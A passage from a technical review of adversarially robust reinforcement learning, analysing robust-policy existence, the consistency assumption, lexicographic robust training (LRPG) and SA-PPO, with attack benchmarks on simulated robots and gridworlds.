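V(x) = min_{y ∈ B(x)} Σ_u π(y, u) [ r(x, u) + γ Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, u) V(x′) ]

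and repeated application of the right-hand side converges to it.

Finding the best policy is harder because one observation may stand for several true states. The adversary can choose separately for each true state, but the policy cannot, so changing its action for that observation can help in one state and hurt in another. Zhang and colleagues define an optimal robust policy as one with the highest worst-case return from every state at once, and show with a three-state example that such a policy may not exist.

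In the example, the policy can stay where it is or move on around a circle from S1 to S2 to S3 and back to S1. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The adversary may show any state at any time. These are the worst-case returns of some policies:

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
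| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave S1, then stay (optimal without disturbance) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on one time in ten | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The first policy would earn 100 without disturbance, but the adversary can make it choose the wrong action every time. The other four are constant policies, so the adversary has no power over them. (The last row is not in the paper. It shows that a fair coin is not the best way to ignore a sensor.)

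The table is enough to prove that no optimal robust policy exists. Always staying earns 100 from S2, so an optimal policy would have to earn 100 there too. The adversary can show the policy any observation while it is in S2, so the policy would have to stay with certainty whatever it observes. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from S1, where choosing by coin toss earns 50.

The designer still has a best policy for each starting state. If the process always starts in S2, always staying is the best policy with or without the adversary, so robustness does not reduce return. If it starts in S1, some other policy is best. For robust MDPs, Grand-Clément likewise distinguishes policies that are optimal for one starting distribution from those that are "uniformly optimal" for all of them. Uncertain dynamics can cause the same problem as faulty sensors. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty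 Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example in which no memoryless policy is optimal for both of two starting states.

Zhang and colleagues also limit how much a given policy can lose. If the total variation distance between its action probabilities in x and in any permitted misreading of x is at most d, its worst-case return from any state is at most αd below its undisturbed return from the same state, where

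α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest absolute reward)

This bound supports training methods that penalise large changes in action probabilities, but it is very loose as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. It also limits only the regret, which is zero for any constant policy.

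### When the optimal policy is already robust

The adversary in the three-state example can hide everything the policy needs to know, but real disturbances are often much weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, observed that attacks on Atari agents change which action the trained network chooses, but typically not which action is best. Based on this, they assumed that every permitted misreading of a state has the same optimal actions as the state itself (a consistency assumption).

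Under this assumption, they prove that the Bellman-optimal policy, the ordinary optimal policy for the undisturbed environment, is also the optimal robust policy. Whatever the adversary shows, the policy picks an action that is optimal in the true state, so it earns the full undisturbed return. No policy can earn more than that, with or without an adversary. Nominal loss and robustness regret are therefore both zero from every state, and the designer does not need any tolerance.

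A 2025 extension by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, restricts the adversary instead of the environment. It defines the intrinsic neighbourhood of x as B(x) without the states whose optimal actions differ from those at x. In an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, the adversary must stay within these neighbourhoods. The theorem then holds by construction for any environment, but it does not cover the misreadings that the definition excludes.

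The theorem's practical value depends on how many misreadings change the optimal action. Li and colleagues argue that very few states can be misread in this way. Suppose the states form a continuous region, there are finitely many actions, and the sensor error is at most ε. On a straight line from a state to a misreading with a different optimal action, the optimal action has to switch somewhere. At the switch, either two actions are equally good or the optimal Q-function, Q*, jumps. So only states within ε of a tie or a jump are affected. Li and colleagues regard ties and jumps as rare in complex tasks and estimate the volume of affected states at around ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state.

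This estimate is too optimistic for most continuous tasks. The 2024 paper proves the estimate for a continuous Q* with ties at only finitely many points. But in two or more dimensions, finitely many points cannot separate regions where different actions are best. The ties must form a boundary, and the volume near a boundary shrinks in proportion to ε, not ε^d. For example, if two sensors each read between 0 and 1 and the best action switches when the first one passes 0.5, an error of up to 0.01 affects 2% of the states. With a hundred sensors, it would still affect 2%, whereas 0.01^100 is practically zero.

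The 2024 paper also remarks that the set of ties can be treated as empty in practical, complex tasks. If Q* is continuous over a connected range of states, an empty set of ties would mean that one action is best everywhere, so the policy would not need a sensor. The remark makes more sense for video games, where the pictures that can occur are isolated points among all possible pictures.

A policy can also spend much of its time in a small part of the state space. For example, a controller that balances a pole by pushing it left or right spends most of its time close to the boundary between the states where it pushes left and those where it pushes right.

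There is a better argument for much the same conclusion, because mistakes near a tie are cheap. Suppose that Q*(x, u) changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, for every action u. When the sensor shows y instead of x, the policy picks the action that is best in y. Between x and y, the value of that action changes by at most Lε, and so does the value of the action that is best in x. The mistake therefore costs at most 2Lε. Adding up the discounted steps gives

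loss of the optimal policy under the worst disturbance ≤ 2Lε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the optimal policy loses at most 0.4. This bound holds for every misreading within ε. It also covers continuous actions, such as a motor's force, where almost any change in the state shifts the optimal action a little, so the consistency assumption nearly always fails. Li and colleagues prove their theorem only for finitely many actions, although they also test their methods on simulated robots with continuous actions.

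So if Q* is smooth and the observation errors are small, optimal policies are already nearly robust. Robustness can seriously conflict with return only when an observation error confuses states with very different Q* values.

### Why ordinary Q-learning still produces fragile agents

If optimal policies are so robust, something else must explain why trained agents fail under tiny attacks. In tests by Li and colleagues, an ordinary DQN agent scored 41,492 on the Atari game RoadRunner without an attack, but 0 when an attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

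Their explanation is that training makes the average error small, while robustness depends on the largest error. For example, if states lie on a line from 0 to 1, a learned Q-function might be correct except in a hundred slivers, spaced 0.01 apart and each 0.00001 wide, where it prefers the wrong action. The policy is wrong in only 0.1% of the states, so it scores well and its average error is tiny. But every state lies within 0.01 of a sliver, so an adversary that can shift the observed state by up to 0.01 can cause a mistake at any time.

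The 2024 paper proves that this can happen for any measure of error that averages over states, including averages of squares or higher powers. In one environment, a Q-function can be arbitrarily close to Q* by such a measure and rank the wrong action highest in almost no states, while nearly every state has a harmful misreading within the allowed range. If the largest error over all states and actions is small instead, harmful misreadings in that environment exist only near the true boundary between actions. Slivers cannot exist farther from the boundary, because an error smaller than half the difference between two actions' true values cannot change which one ranks higher.

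Q* is unknown during training, so DQN cannot reduce the distance to it directly. It instead reduces the Bellman error, the gap between Q(x, u) and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the largest Bellman error is δ, no Q-value differs from Q* by more than δ/(1 − γ). But DQN minimises the average Bellman error over visited states, and a small average gives no such guarantee. The 2025 paper extends the argument to policy-gradient methods. It interprets a PPO update as reducing the average distance between the current policy and an improved one, and proves that a small average again allows harmful misreadings near every state.

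These theorems show that ordinary training can produce a fragile network, but not that any particular network is fragile in this way. The experiments support the explanation indirectly. Li and colleagues cannot compute a maximum over all states, so they give more weight to the worst errors in each batch of training data and search around each state for the altered observation that causes the largest error. On RoadRunner, one version of the resulting agent scored 49,398 without attack and 49,456 under the attack that had reduced the ordinary agent's score to 0. When the attack could change observations by up to 5/255, the score fell to 15,592. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent was trained only for changes up to 1/255.

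Even where the two optima coincide, training may not reach them. In the same group's robot experiments, described earlier, training against an adversary produced policies that performed far below the optimum.

### Both results in the two-state example

The two-state example shows how much depends on the permitted misreadings. Always playing L earns 0.5 per step whatever the sensor shows. The worst-case return of the optimal policy, which plays L in A and R in B, depends on what the adversary may do:

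| Permitted misreadings | Worst-case return of the optimal policy | Best worst-case return of any policy | Nominal loss needed to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B as A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A as B | −4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | −4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If state A can be misread as state B, a robust policy loses half of the nominal return. Excluding misreadings that change the optimal action removes the conflict between robustness and return, but A and B need different actions, so this excludes every misreading in the example. The intrinsic adversary of Li and colleagues could therefore only report the true state. Their theorem applies here, but it doesn't help someone with an unreliable sensor.

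The second row shows that the consistency assumption is sufficient but not necessary. Reading B as A changes the optimal action and halves the optimal policy's return. But no other policy does better in the worst case, so giving up nominal return gains nothing. If an engineer can make the sensor err only in this direction, for instance by having it report A whenever the reading is ambiguous, the ordinary optimal policy gives the best available guarantee.

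In the last two rows, an optimal robust policy may exist even though robustness reduces return. With γ = 0.9, always playing L has the highest worst-case return from both states, so it is an optimal robust policy by Zhang and colleagues' definition. If both misreadings are possible and γ is below 2/11, no optimal robust policy exists, because the immediate reward for playing R when starting in B outweighs the later losses in A, and the two starting states therefore require different policies. Whether an optimal robust policy exists is thus a separate question from whether robustness reduces return, although later papers often cite the non-existence theorem as a sign of a conflict between robustness and return.

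### Which sensors satisfy the assumptions

The consistency assumption is most plausible for a camera with slight pixel noise, because a change of 1/255 per pixel rarely makes one traffic scene look like another that requires a different action. Fog or glare can do so by hiding a pedestrian completely.

A thermometer accurate to half a degree violates the assumption whenever the room is within half a degree of the temperature at which heating becomes worthwhile. But the violation is harmless, because heating and not heating are worth almost the same near that temperature. The same is true of many position and speed sensors, as long as the value of each action changes gradually with the reading.

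The value of an action can also change abruptly with position. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS and may crash into a wall if the reported position is slightly off. An error of half a metre makes little difference on an open road but can cause a crash next to the wall. The same sensor can therefore satisfy the assumption on one part of a route and violate it on another. Robustness makes the route longer in this example, because the car has to keep its distance from the wall.

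Sensors with only a few possible readings are the hardest case. A switch that reports whether a door is open, or whether a gripper holds an object, cannot be wrong by a small amount. If its two readings call for different actions, every error violates the assumption. Better hardware makes errors rarer, which reduces the average loss in return, but it doesn't reduce the loss from each error or improve a worst-case return that still allows for errors.

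Some faults fall outside all of these theorems about observations. A frozen sensor is one, because Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary that considers only the current state. They also consider only policies without memory, whereas a policy that remembers earlier readings could notice that the temperature has not changed for an hour and stop trusting the thermometer.

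## Which policies are robust, and how to limit the return given up

When the consistency assumption fails, a designer may have to make the policy itself more robust. Jarne Ornia and colleagues identify the policies that noise cannot harm and propose a training method that moves a policy towards them while limiting the loss of nominal return.

### Noise as averaging

Their model, the observationally disturbed MDP, is an ordinary MDP with finitely many states plus a noise kernel T, which affects only what the policy observes. (The state-adversarial MDP is the special case in which T always shows one particular false state.)

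A policy without memory is a table with a row of action probabilities for each state. The noise operator turns a policy π into its disturbed version ⟨π,T⟩ by replacing the row for each state x with a weighted average of all the rows, where the row for state y has weight T(y | x).

### Four sets of policies

Jarne Ornia and colleagues define four sets of policies:

| Set | Condition | What the set depends on |
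| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant policies | All rows are the same | Nothing |
| Fixed points of the noise operator | ⟨π,T⟩ = π | The noise |
| Policies with zero noise disadvantage | D(x, T) = 0 in every state | Noise, dynamics and reward |
| Maximally robust policies | Robustness regret is at most zero | Noise, dynamics, reward and starting states |

The noise disadvantage D is the expected loss from letting noise corrupt a single decision in x and then following π without noise:

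D(x, T) = V(x) − Σ_u ⟨π,T⟩(x, u) Q(x, u)

Their inclusion theorem states that each set in the table lies inside the next. The proof needs only the definitions and a discount factor below 1.

A constant policy has identical rows, and a weighted average of identical rows is the same row. So every constant policy is a fixed point under any noise.

If a policy is a fixed point, its disturbed version chooses actions with the same probabilities. The sum in the definition of D then equals the policy's own average Q-value, V(x), so D is zero in every state.

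The remaining step has to deal with errors that recur. Let V′ be the value of the disturbed policy. By definition, V(x) is D(x, T) plus the value of one corrupted decision followed by clean ones, while V′(x) is the value of a corrupted decision followed by more corrupted ones. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves

V(x) − V′(x) = D(x, T) + γ E[ V(x′) − V′(x′) ],

where x′ is the state that follows the corrupted decision. If D is zero everywhere, the gap between V and V′ in any state is γ times an average of the gaps in other states. The largest gap can then be no bigger than γ times itself, so it must be zero. The policy earns the same with and without noise, and its regret is zero.

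Applying the equation repeatedly also shows that regret is exactly the expected discounted sum of D over the states the disturbed policy visits. For the optimal policy in the two-state example, D is 2 in A and 0.2 in B when the error rate is 0.2. Their average, 1.1, is the regret per step.

None of the inclusions holds in reverse. Suppose a faulty location sensor mixes up rooms on the same floor of a building but never floors. A policy that heats only upstairs is then a fixed point without being constant. For the next inclusion, the 2022 preprint by Jarne Ornia and colleagues gives an example with two actions that are equally good in every state. A policy that uses one action in half of the states and the other in the rest is not a fixed point of uniform noise, but it loses no return when the noise mixes up the states.

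A maximally robust policy can also have a nonzero noise disadvantage, because losses in one state can cancel gains in another. If L earned 1 and R earned 0 in both A and B, a policy that played L in A and R in B would earn 0.5 per step. An error rate of p would lower its reward by p per visit to A and raise it by p per visit to B, so its regret would be zero.

### Rewards that widen or narrow the sets

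The number of policies that noise can harm depends on the reward function. The preprint illustrates this with two states whose transitions do not depend on the action. If the reward is 10 in one state and 0 in the other regardless of the action, every policy earns the same return and is maximally robust. If the reward of 10 requires a particular action in that state, noise changes the return of every policy that is not constant.

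Jarne Ornia and colleagues generalise this in a corollary for environments where every policy keeps visiting every state. They claim that some reward function makes all policies maximally robust, and that another makes only the fixed points maximally robust. A constant reward proves the first claim, but the proof of the second has several gaps.

The proof begins with a maximally robust policy that is not a fixed point. Noise changes the probability of some action in some state under this policy, and the proof defines a reward given only for taking that action in that state. This reward depends on the policy, and another policy may need a different one, so the proof does not show that the single reward function in the corollary exists.

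The proof also assumes that noise lowers the return. If noise makes the rewarded action more likely, the return can rise, which makes the regret negative. The definition counts any policy with regret of at most zero as maximally robust, so such a policy stays in the set that the proof was meant to exclude it from. Noise may also change how often the policy reaches the rewarded state, which the proof does not account for.

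These gaps cannot all be repaired, because the second claim is false in the two-state example under any reward function. Actions in this example do not affect later states, so regret depends only on the difference between the policy's two rows, and swapping the rows reverses the sign of the regret. For any policy whose rows differ, either the policy or its swapped version therefore has a regret of at most zero, and neither is a fixed point if the sensor is ever wrong.

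Requiring a regret of exactly zero would make the claim true for two states and two actions, but not for three states. With three states and two actions, a policy has three free probabilities, one per state. If actions do not affect later states, zero regret is a single linear equation, so the set of policies that satisfy it has at least two dimensions. If the noise can confuse all the states, the fixed points are the constant policies, which form a set of only one dimension, so some policies with zero regret are not fixed points.

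A weaker statement does hold. If there are two actions, they don't affect later states, and one earns more than the other in each state, then only fixed points have zero noise disadvantage. These errors do not affect the training method, which does not rely on the corollary.

### Return first, robustness second

A designer could train for robustness by subtracting a penalty from the return, but would have to guess the penalty's weight. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead use lexicographic reinforcement learning, which ranks objectives by priority and uses each later objective only to choose among policies that are equally good on the earlier ones. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, relax "equally good" to "within a tolerance of the best". With return as the first objective and robustness as the second, this gives the earlier design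 problem of finding the most robust policy whose nominal loss is at most ε.

This tolerance is relative to the best achievable return. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) distinguish such "slack" from an absolute threshold in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. For example, slack might require arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, while a threshold might require arriving within 30 minutes. Slack suits a designer who does not know in advance what return is achievable, but it requires estimating the optimum during training.

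The tolerance can also apply to each decision instead of the whole return. Skalse and colleagues analyse such a method, which learns Q-values and treats actions within τ of the best as equally good. They prove that the loss on the first objective is then at most τ/(1 − γ) in the limit. With γ = 0.99, a designer who wants to lose no more than 1 in total must set τ to 0.01. This is strict for decisions with few serious consequences, but necessary because a small loss may recur at every step.

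### Choosing noise for training

The lexicographically robust policy gradient (LRPG) needs some noise to train against, although the real noise is unknown. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use an artificial kernel T̃ and penalise the difference between the policy and its disturbed version:

F(π) = ½ Σ_x μ(x) Σ_u ( π(x, u) − ⟨π,T̃⟩(x, u) )²

Here μ(x) is the share of time the policy spends in state x. If every state has a positive share, F is zero exactly when the policy is a fixed point of T̃.

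They choose T̃ so that its only fixed points are the constant policies. By the inclusion theorem, these are also fixed points of any real noise, so moving a policy towards them does not require guessing the noise correctly. In the building with the faulty location sensor, training against noise that mixes up only rooms on the same floor would not push a policy to act the same way on different floors, so it would not prepare the policy for a deployed sensor that mixed up floors.

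A kernel has this property if repeated misreadings can lead from any state to any other. The proof starts with the state in which a fixed-point policy chooses some action with the highest probability. That probability is an average over the states the sensor might show, so the action must be equally likely in all of them. The same argument applies to the states they can be misread as, and eventually to every state. Uniform and Gaussian noise have the property in continuous state spaces under mild conditions.

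Constant policies usually earn little, so the designer does not want training to reach them unless the tolerance allows it. Until training reaches a constant policy, the details of T̃ still matter. Noise that confuses only neighbouring states has the right fixed points. However, F then penalises differences between neighbours directly, and differences between distant states only through the chain of states between them.

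Reducing F takes little computation. For each visited state x, the program samples a misreading y from T̃ and moves the action probabilities in x slightly towards those in y. This update differs from the exact gradient of F because it ignores how the action probabilities in x affect the disturbed policy in other states. But averaging over misreadings never increases the largest difference between two policies, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues use this to prove that the update converges to a fixed point when the policy is a table.

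They also test a version that penalises the noise disadvantage instead. This can leave more policies to choose from, since a policy may react to its sensor wherever mistakes are harmless. However, this version requires a learned Q-function, and they do not prove that it converges. The argument about unknown noise also fails here, because gains from some misreadings can cancel losses from others under T̃ but not under the real noise.

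### A fixed penalty and a multiplier

In the two-state example, a is the probability of playing R in A and b is the probability of playing L in B. With an error rate of 0.2 in training, the penalty F is 0.04(1 − a − b)². If a designer maximises the return per step minus 12.5 times F, the resulting policy plays L in B with probability 0.5 and has a nominal loss of 0.25. If the designer doubles every reward, the same weight has no effect, and training produces the ordinary optimal policy. The penalty's weight alone therefore does not set a limit on the loss.

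The constrained version maximises −F subject to J(π) ≥ k̂ − ε, where k̂ is an estimate of the best return. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit by acting as an adjustable weight on return:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (k̂ − ε − J(π)))

The multiplier method finds the penalty weight that fits the chosen tolerance. The step size η is small. λ rises when the return is below the limit, which gives return more weight in training, and falls when the return is above it, which gives robustness more weight. With ε = 0.25, the process should settle at the coin toss in B with λ = 0.08, which is equivalent to a penalty weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5. If the rewards and the tolerance both doubled, λ would adjust and the policy would stay the same.

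### A problem with the LRPG update

LRPG combines this rule with the multi-speed training scheme of Skalse and colleagues. Its update of the policy's weights θ is

θ ← θ + (β₁ + λβ₂) ∇J(θ) − β₂ ∇F(θ),

with the approximate gradient in place of ∇F. The learning rates β₁ and β₂ control how strongly return and robustness affect the policy. The program keeps updating k̂ until the return stops improving, and then holds it fixed as the reference for the tolerance.

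The β₁ term keeps pushing the return up even when the return is above the limit, and λ can only add to this push because it is never negative. The published proof does not address this problem. The experiments in the preprint start with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 1 and λ = 0. In the two-state example with 20% training noise, these values push b down with strength 1, while the robustness term pushes it up with strength 0.2 at most. So b stays at zero, and LRPG returns the optimal policy without using any of the tolerance. The most robust policy within the tolerance would have b = 2ε.

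The learning rates from the convergence theory make this worse, since they require β₂ to shrink to zero relative to β₁. Skalse and colleagues designed the scheme for a tolerance that shrinks to zero during training, in which case the robustness objective only has to choose among policies already optimal for return. Tercan and Prabhu make the related criticism that the scheme covers only strict lexicographic order and cannot treat all values above a threshold as equal. Dropping the separate β₁ term once k̂ is fixed would leave only λ to protect the return, and the two-state example would then reach the intended solution.

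LRPG can still gain robustness where many policies earn almost the same return, as in a maze with several equally short routes. This may partly explain why it helped in experiments while giving up little nominal return.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that they set the tolerance to ε = 0.99k̂ to deviate as little as possible from the original objective, but under their constraint this would allow a policy to lose 99% of its return. They may have meant that the policy must keep 99%, which would be ε = 0.01k̂.

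In the preprint's experiments, sparse rewards also required delaying the robustness term until a third of the training steps had passed. When the term was active from the start, training often settled on a constant policy before the agent had solved the task even once. Skalse and colleagues describe similar behaviour as a graceful failure. At a busy intersection, their algorithms still improved the second objective, reaching the destination, when they could not reduce collisions. But if the second objective is robustness, this kind of failure produces a policy that ignores its sensors and cannot do its task.

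### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem for LRPG states that training converges, with probability 1, to a policy that minimises F within the tolerance. The two-state example contradicts the claim that the policy minimises F. The claim that nominal loss stays within the tolerance is more plausible, because the β₁ term only increases the weight on return, but it also depends on several assumptions.

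Every policy must keep returning to every state, without a fixed cycle. The heater example from the first section violates this assumption. If the heater always runs, the room never gets cold again, and under the optimal policy the room alternates strictly between cold and warm. A robot that can break permanently would also violate the assumption.

The proof that the robustness rule converges applies only to tables with a separate entry for each state and action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this result as motivation for using the rule with neural networks.

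The original training algorithm must converge. Skalse and colleagues derive convergence for A2C, a relative of A3C, with a linear value estimate, but only to a local optimum and up to an approximation error. For PPO, they derive convergence to a global optimum under conditions that include two-layer networks. The remaining error disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide. If training reaches only a local optimum, the tolerance ε limits the loss relative to that optimum, and the policy could be much further than ε from J*. Errors in estimating k̂ also shift the limit.

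The proof also assumes that any weighted sum of invex functions is invex, which is not true in general. For a maximisation problem, a function is invex if every point with zero gradient is a global maximum. The functions 3.5x + 2 sin x, which always rises, and −3x, which always falls, are both invex because neither has a point with zero gradient. But their sum, 0.5x + 2 sin x, has peaks where an uphill search gets stuck. The proof by Skalse and colleagues uses the same step for objectives that share a form, whereas return and F do not, as the preprint acknowledges. To be valid, the proof would have to show that the weighted sum of these particular objectives is invex.

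Even a correct version of the theorem would establish only a bound on nominal loss and convergence in the limit, which are the narrow senses of "explainability" and "verifiability" described earlier. Neither result would explain the policy's behaviour to an operator or certify the preprint's networks, which were trained for at most a million steps.

### Closeness to a robust policy

Training usually stops near a robust set rather than inside it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a policy at total variation distance *a* from the nearest constant policy is at most *a* from the nearest fixed point of any noise kernel. This follows from the inclusion theorem, since constant policies are fixed points of every kernel.

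As with other distances between actions, this does not limit the lost reward. Suppose a policy in the two-state example always plays L in A and plays it 98% of the time in B. Its distance from the constant policy that plays L 99% of the time is only 0.01. With an error rate of 0.2, its regret is 0.022 per step. If the reward for R in A were −9,999 instead of −9, the distance would be the same, but the regret would be about 20 per step.

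A bound on regret needs information about the cost of mistakes. Let G be the largest difference between the Q-values of the best and worst actions in any state. If the policy is within a of a fixed point in every state, then so is its disturbed version, because averaging cannot increase the largest distance. The two are thus at most 2a apart, and the exact formula for regret gives

robustness regret ≤ 2aG / (1 − γ).

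In the modified example, with γ = 0.9, the bound is 2,000 and the actual discounted regret is about 200. The bound is loose, but unlike the distance alone, it depends on how severe the mistakes are. Like the distance, F does not reflect severity, since it counts errors in A and B equally even though an error in A is ten times as severe.

### Later methods with proved bounds

Later work on lexicographic learning has replaced some guarantees of eventual convergence with bounds on the loss during training. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, give what they describe as the first algorithm for reinforcement learning with several objectives that has such a bound. The loss, which they call "regret", is the total reward that the learner misses during training compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. It is different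 from robustness regret.

For N episodes of H steps each, and an environment described linearly by d features, the regret on objective i is with high probability at most about

(1 + c + … + c^(i−1)) · dH²√N,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. If the linear description is slightly wrong, an additional term grows in proportion to N, and the average loss need not disappear.

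The constant c limits how much a lower-priority objective can gain for each unit sacrificed on a higher one. In an example from Xue and colleagues, one action has the values (5, 5, 5) on three objectives and another has (4, 10, 1). The first action is lexicographically better, but a learner with uncertain estimates may not yet distinguish 4 from 5. If it keeps both actions and moves on to the second objective, it will discard the better one because 10 is far above 5. Their algorithm avoids this by using c to widen its margin for discarding actions. The designer must supply c, and Xue and colleagues leave open whether comparable bounds are possible without this assumption.

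For bandits, which are problems with a single decision per round, Xue et al. (2025) prove a matching lower bound in *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits*, so the dependence on this trade-off constant is unavoidable there. With two objectives, they do not need to know the constant, but the regret bound then grows faster. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan et al., 2026) uses information from all objectives at once and obtains results better than the known lower bound for a single objective. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) extends regret bounds to problems with a low-rank matrix structure, using an initial exploration phase whose length grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

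These bounds do not apply to LRPG because they assume that each objective is a sum of rewards for individual states and actions, while F compares the policy's action probabilities in different states. The bound for full reinforcement learning also measures loss against a strictly lexicographic optimum, which would not give up any return for robustness. Tercan and Prabhu allow thresholds, and their algorithm adjusts each update to improve the most important unmet objective without harming those above it. They support it with experiments but do not prove a regret bound.

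## Training experiments with and without disturbance

We can infer little from the theorems about the neural networks that engineers deploy, so most of the evidence on how much robustness reduces undisturbed performance comes from experiments. Experimenters usually train agents with several methods, then measure each agent's return both without disturbance and under a set of attacks. Comparing the undisturbed returns gives an estimate of the nominal loss, and comparing the returns under attack shows how much robustness the designer gained.

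Many of these tests use robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as Hopper, Ant and the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Most attacks change only what the policy observes. Experimenters rescale the sensor readings to a common range, then let the attack shift each reading by up to a fixed amount, such as 0.075 for Hopper.

The same training method can produce a much better or worse agent with a different random seed. In their study of the tension between optimality and robustness, Li and colleagues therefore trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. The spread they report with each return covers 50 episodes, not the 17 training runs. An engineer who trains one agent has an even chance of getting one that performs below the median.

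### SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR

SA-PPO adds a penalty to PPO for actions that change when the observation changes. It comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the paper that introduced the state-adversarial MDP. For a robot, a PPO policy computes a mean action μ(x) from the observed state x and adds random noise with covariance matrix C. The penalty is

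½ Σ_x max_{y ∈ B(x)} (μ(y) − μ(x))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(y) − μ(x))

For each visited state x, the program looks for the permitted misreading y that changes the mean action most. With one motor and noise of standard deviation 0.2, a misreading that shifts the mean action by 0.1 adds ½ × (0.1/0.2)² = 0.125 to the penalty.

The justification for the penalty is the earlier bound on lost return. Like that bound, the penalty does not depend on whether a change in action does harm. The designer also has to find the penalty's weight by trial, and Zhang and colleagues tried six values between 0.003 and 1.

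An ordinary uphill search for the worst misreading cannot start from the accurate observation, because the change in the action is zero there, which is its minimum, and so the gradient is also zero. One version of SA-PPO adds random noise to the search steps, which finds a bad misreading but perhaps not the worst one. Another version computes an upper bound on the change over all permitted misreadings and penalises that bound.

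RADIAL, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), also trains with bounds. It passes a range for each sensor reading through the network layer by layer to compute output ranges that are guaranteed to contain every possible output. It then calculates its penalty from these output ranges. WocaR, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), estimates the policy's worst-case value and combines this estimate with a penalty similar to SA-PPO's.

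The first results for SA-PPO showed that robust training need not lower the undisturbed return. On Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 state dimensions, ordinary PPO earned 5271 undisturbed and 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while SA-PPO earned 6624 and 6074. In the Atari game BankHeist, a version for DQN scored 5% less than ordinary DQN when undisturbed, but 1006 instead of 56 under attack.

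Attacking the agent during training worked much worse. When Zhang and colleagues attacked PPO at half of its training steps, its return on Humanoid without disturbance fell to 234. Their choice of attack may partly explain this. PPO does not learn a Q-function, so they searched for the false state y with the lowest value V(y). This value measures how bad it would be to be in y, not how badly the action chosen for y would turn out in the true state. But the same approach also cut the return of DDPG, which does learn a Q-function, from 3302 to 973 on Hopper.

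### Random, critic-based and learned attacks

A random attack adds noise without taking the policy into account. A critic-based attack uses a Q-function, also called a critic, to find the observation error that leads to the worst action. If the critic is poor, this attack may fail even when the policy is fragile. To avoid this problem, the robust Sarsa (RS) attack learns a new Q-function for the policy under test, and the maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses no Q-function.

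An ordinary Q-function gives the value of an action assuming no further disturbance follows. A critic-based attack therefore picks each misreading as if it were the last. A learned attack trains an adversary over whole episodes, so the adversary can pick a misreading that does less damage now but brings the robot into a position where a later one topples it.

These are the returns that Li and colleagues measured on Hopper:

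| Attack | Choice of false observation | PPO | SA-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Accurate observation | 3081 | 3518 |
| Random | Uniform noise | 2923 | 2835 |
| Critic | Worst action according to a Q-function | 2035 | 3662 |
| MAD | Largest change in action | 1763 | 3045 |
| RS | Worst action according to a newly learned Q-function | 756 | 1407 |
| PA-AD | Trained adversary picks a direction, and a gradient step follows it | 823 | 1286 |
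| SA-RL | Trained adversary picks the observation | 79 | 1476 |

With the same budget of 0.075, PPO lost 5% of its return under random noise and 97% under SA-RL, so testing with random noise alone would have made this policy seem robust.

These returns are only upper limits on the worst-case return, which for PPO may be well below 79. In 2020, the strongest attack Zhang and colleagues tried left a similar PPO policy on Hopper with a return of 734. A year later, the SA-RL attack lowered the known limit by about 90%, though the policy was no weaker.

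Comparisons between methods have the same problem. If attacks reduce one policy's return to 1300 and another's to 1200, the first may still have the lower worst-case return, because a better search might find a more damaging attack on it. This is most likely when a defence makes the attack's gradients uninformative without removing the harmful misreadings.

### LRPG in gridworlds

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested LRPG in three small gridworlds. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent must reach a target without stepping into lava, and in DynamicObstacles it must avoid moving obstacles. The agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it as integers, with different values for lava, obstacles and other features, so uniform noise of up to 2 (1.5 in LavaCrossing) can make one feature look like another.

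They trained ten agents per method and reported the score of the median agent over 50 runs. The table includes LRPG agents that trained with uniform noise and others that trained with Gaussian noise:

| Gridworld | Test disturbance | PPO | LRPG (uniform) | LRPG (Gaussian) | SA-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LavaGap | None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
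| | Adversary | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | None | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| | Uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| | Adversary | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
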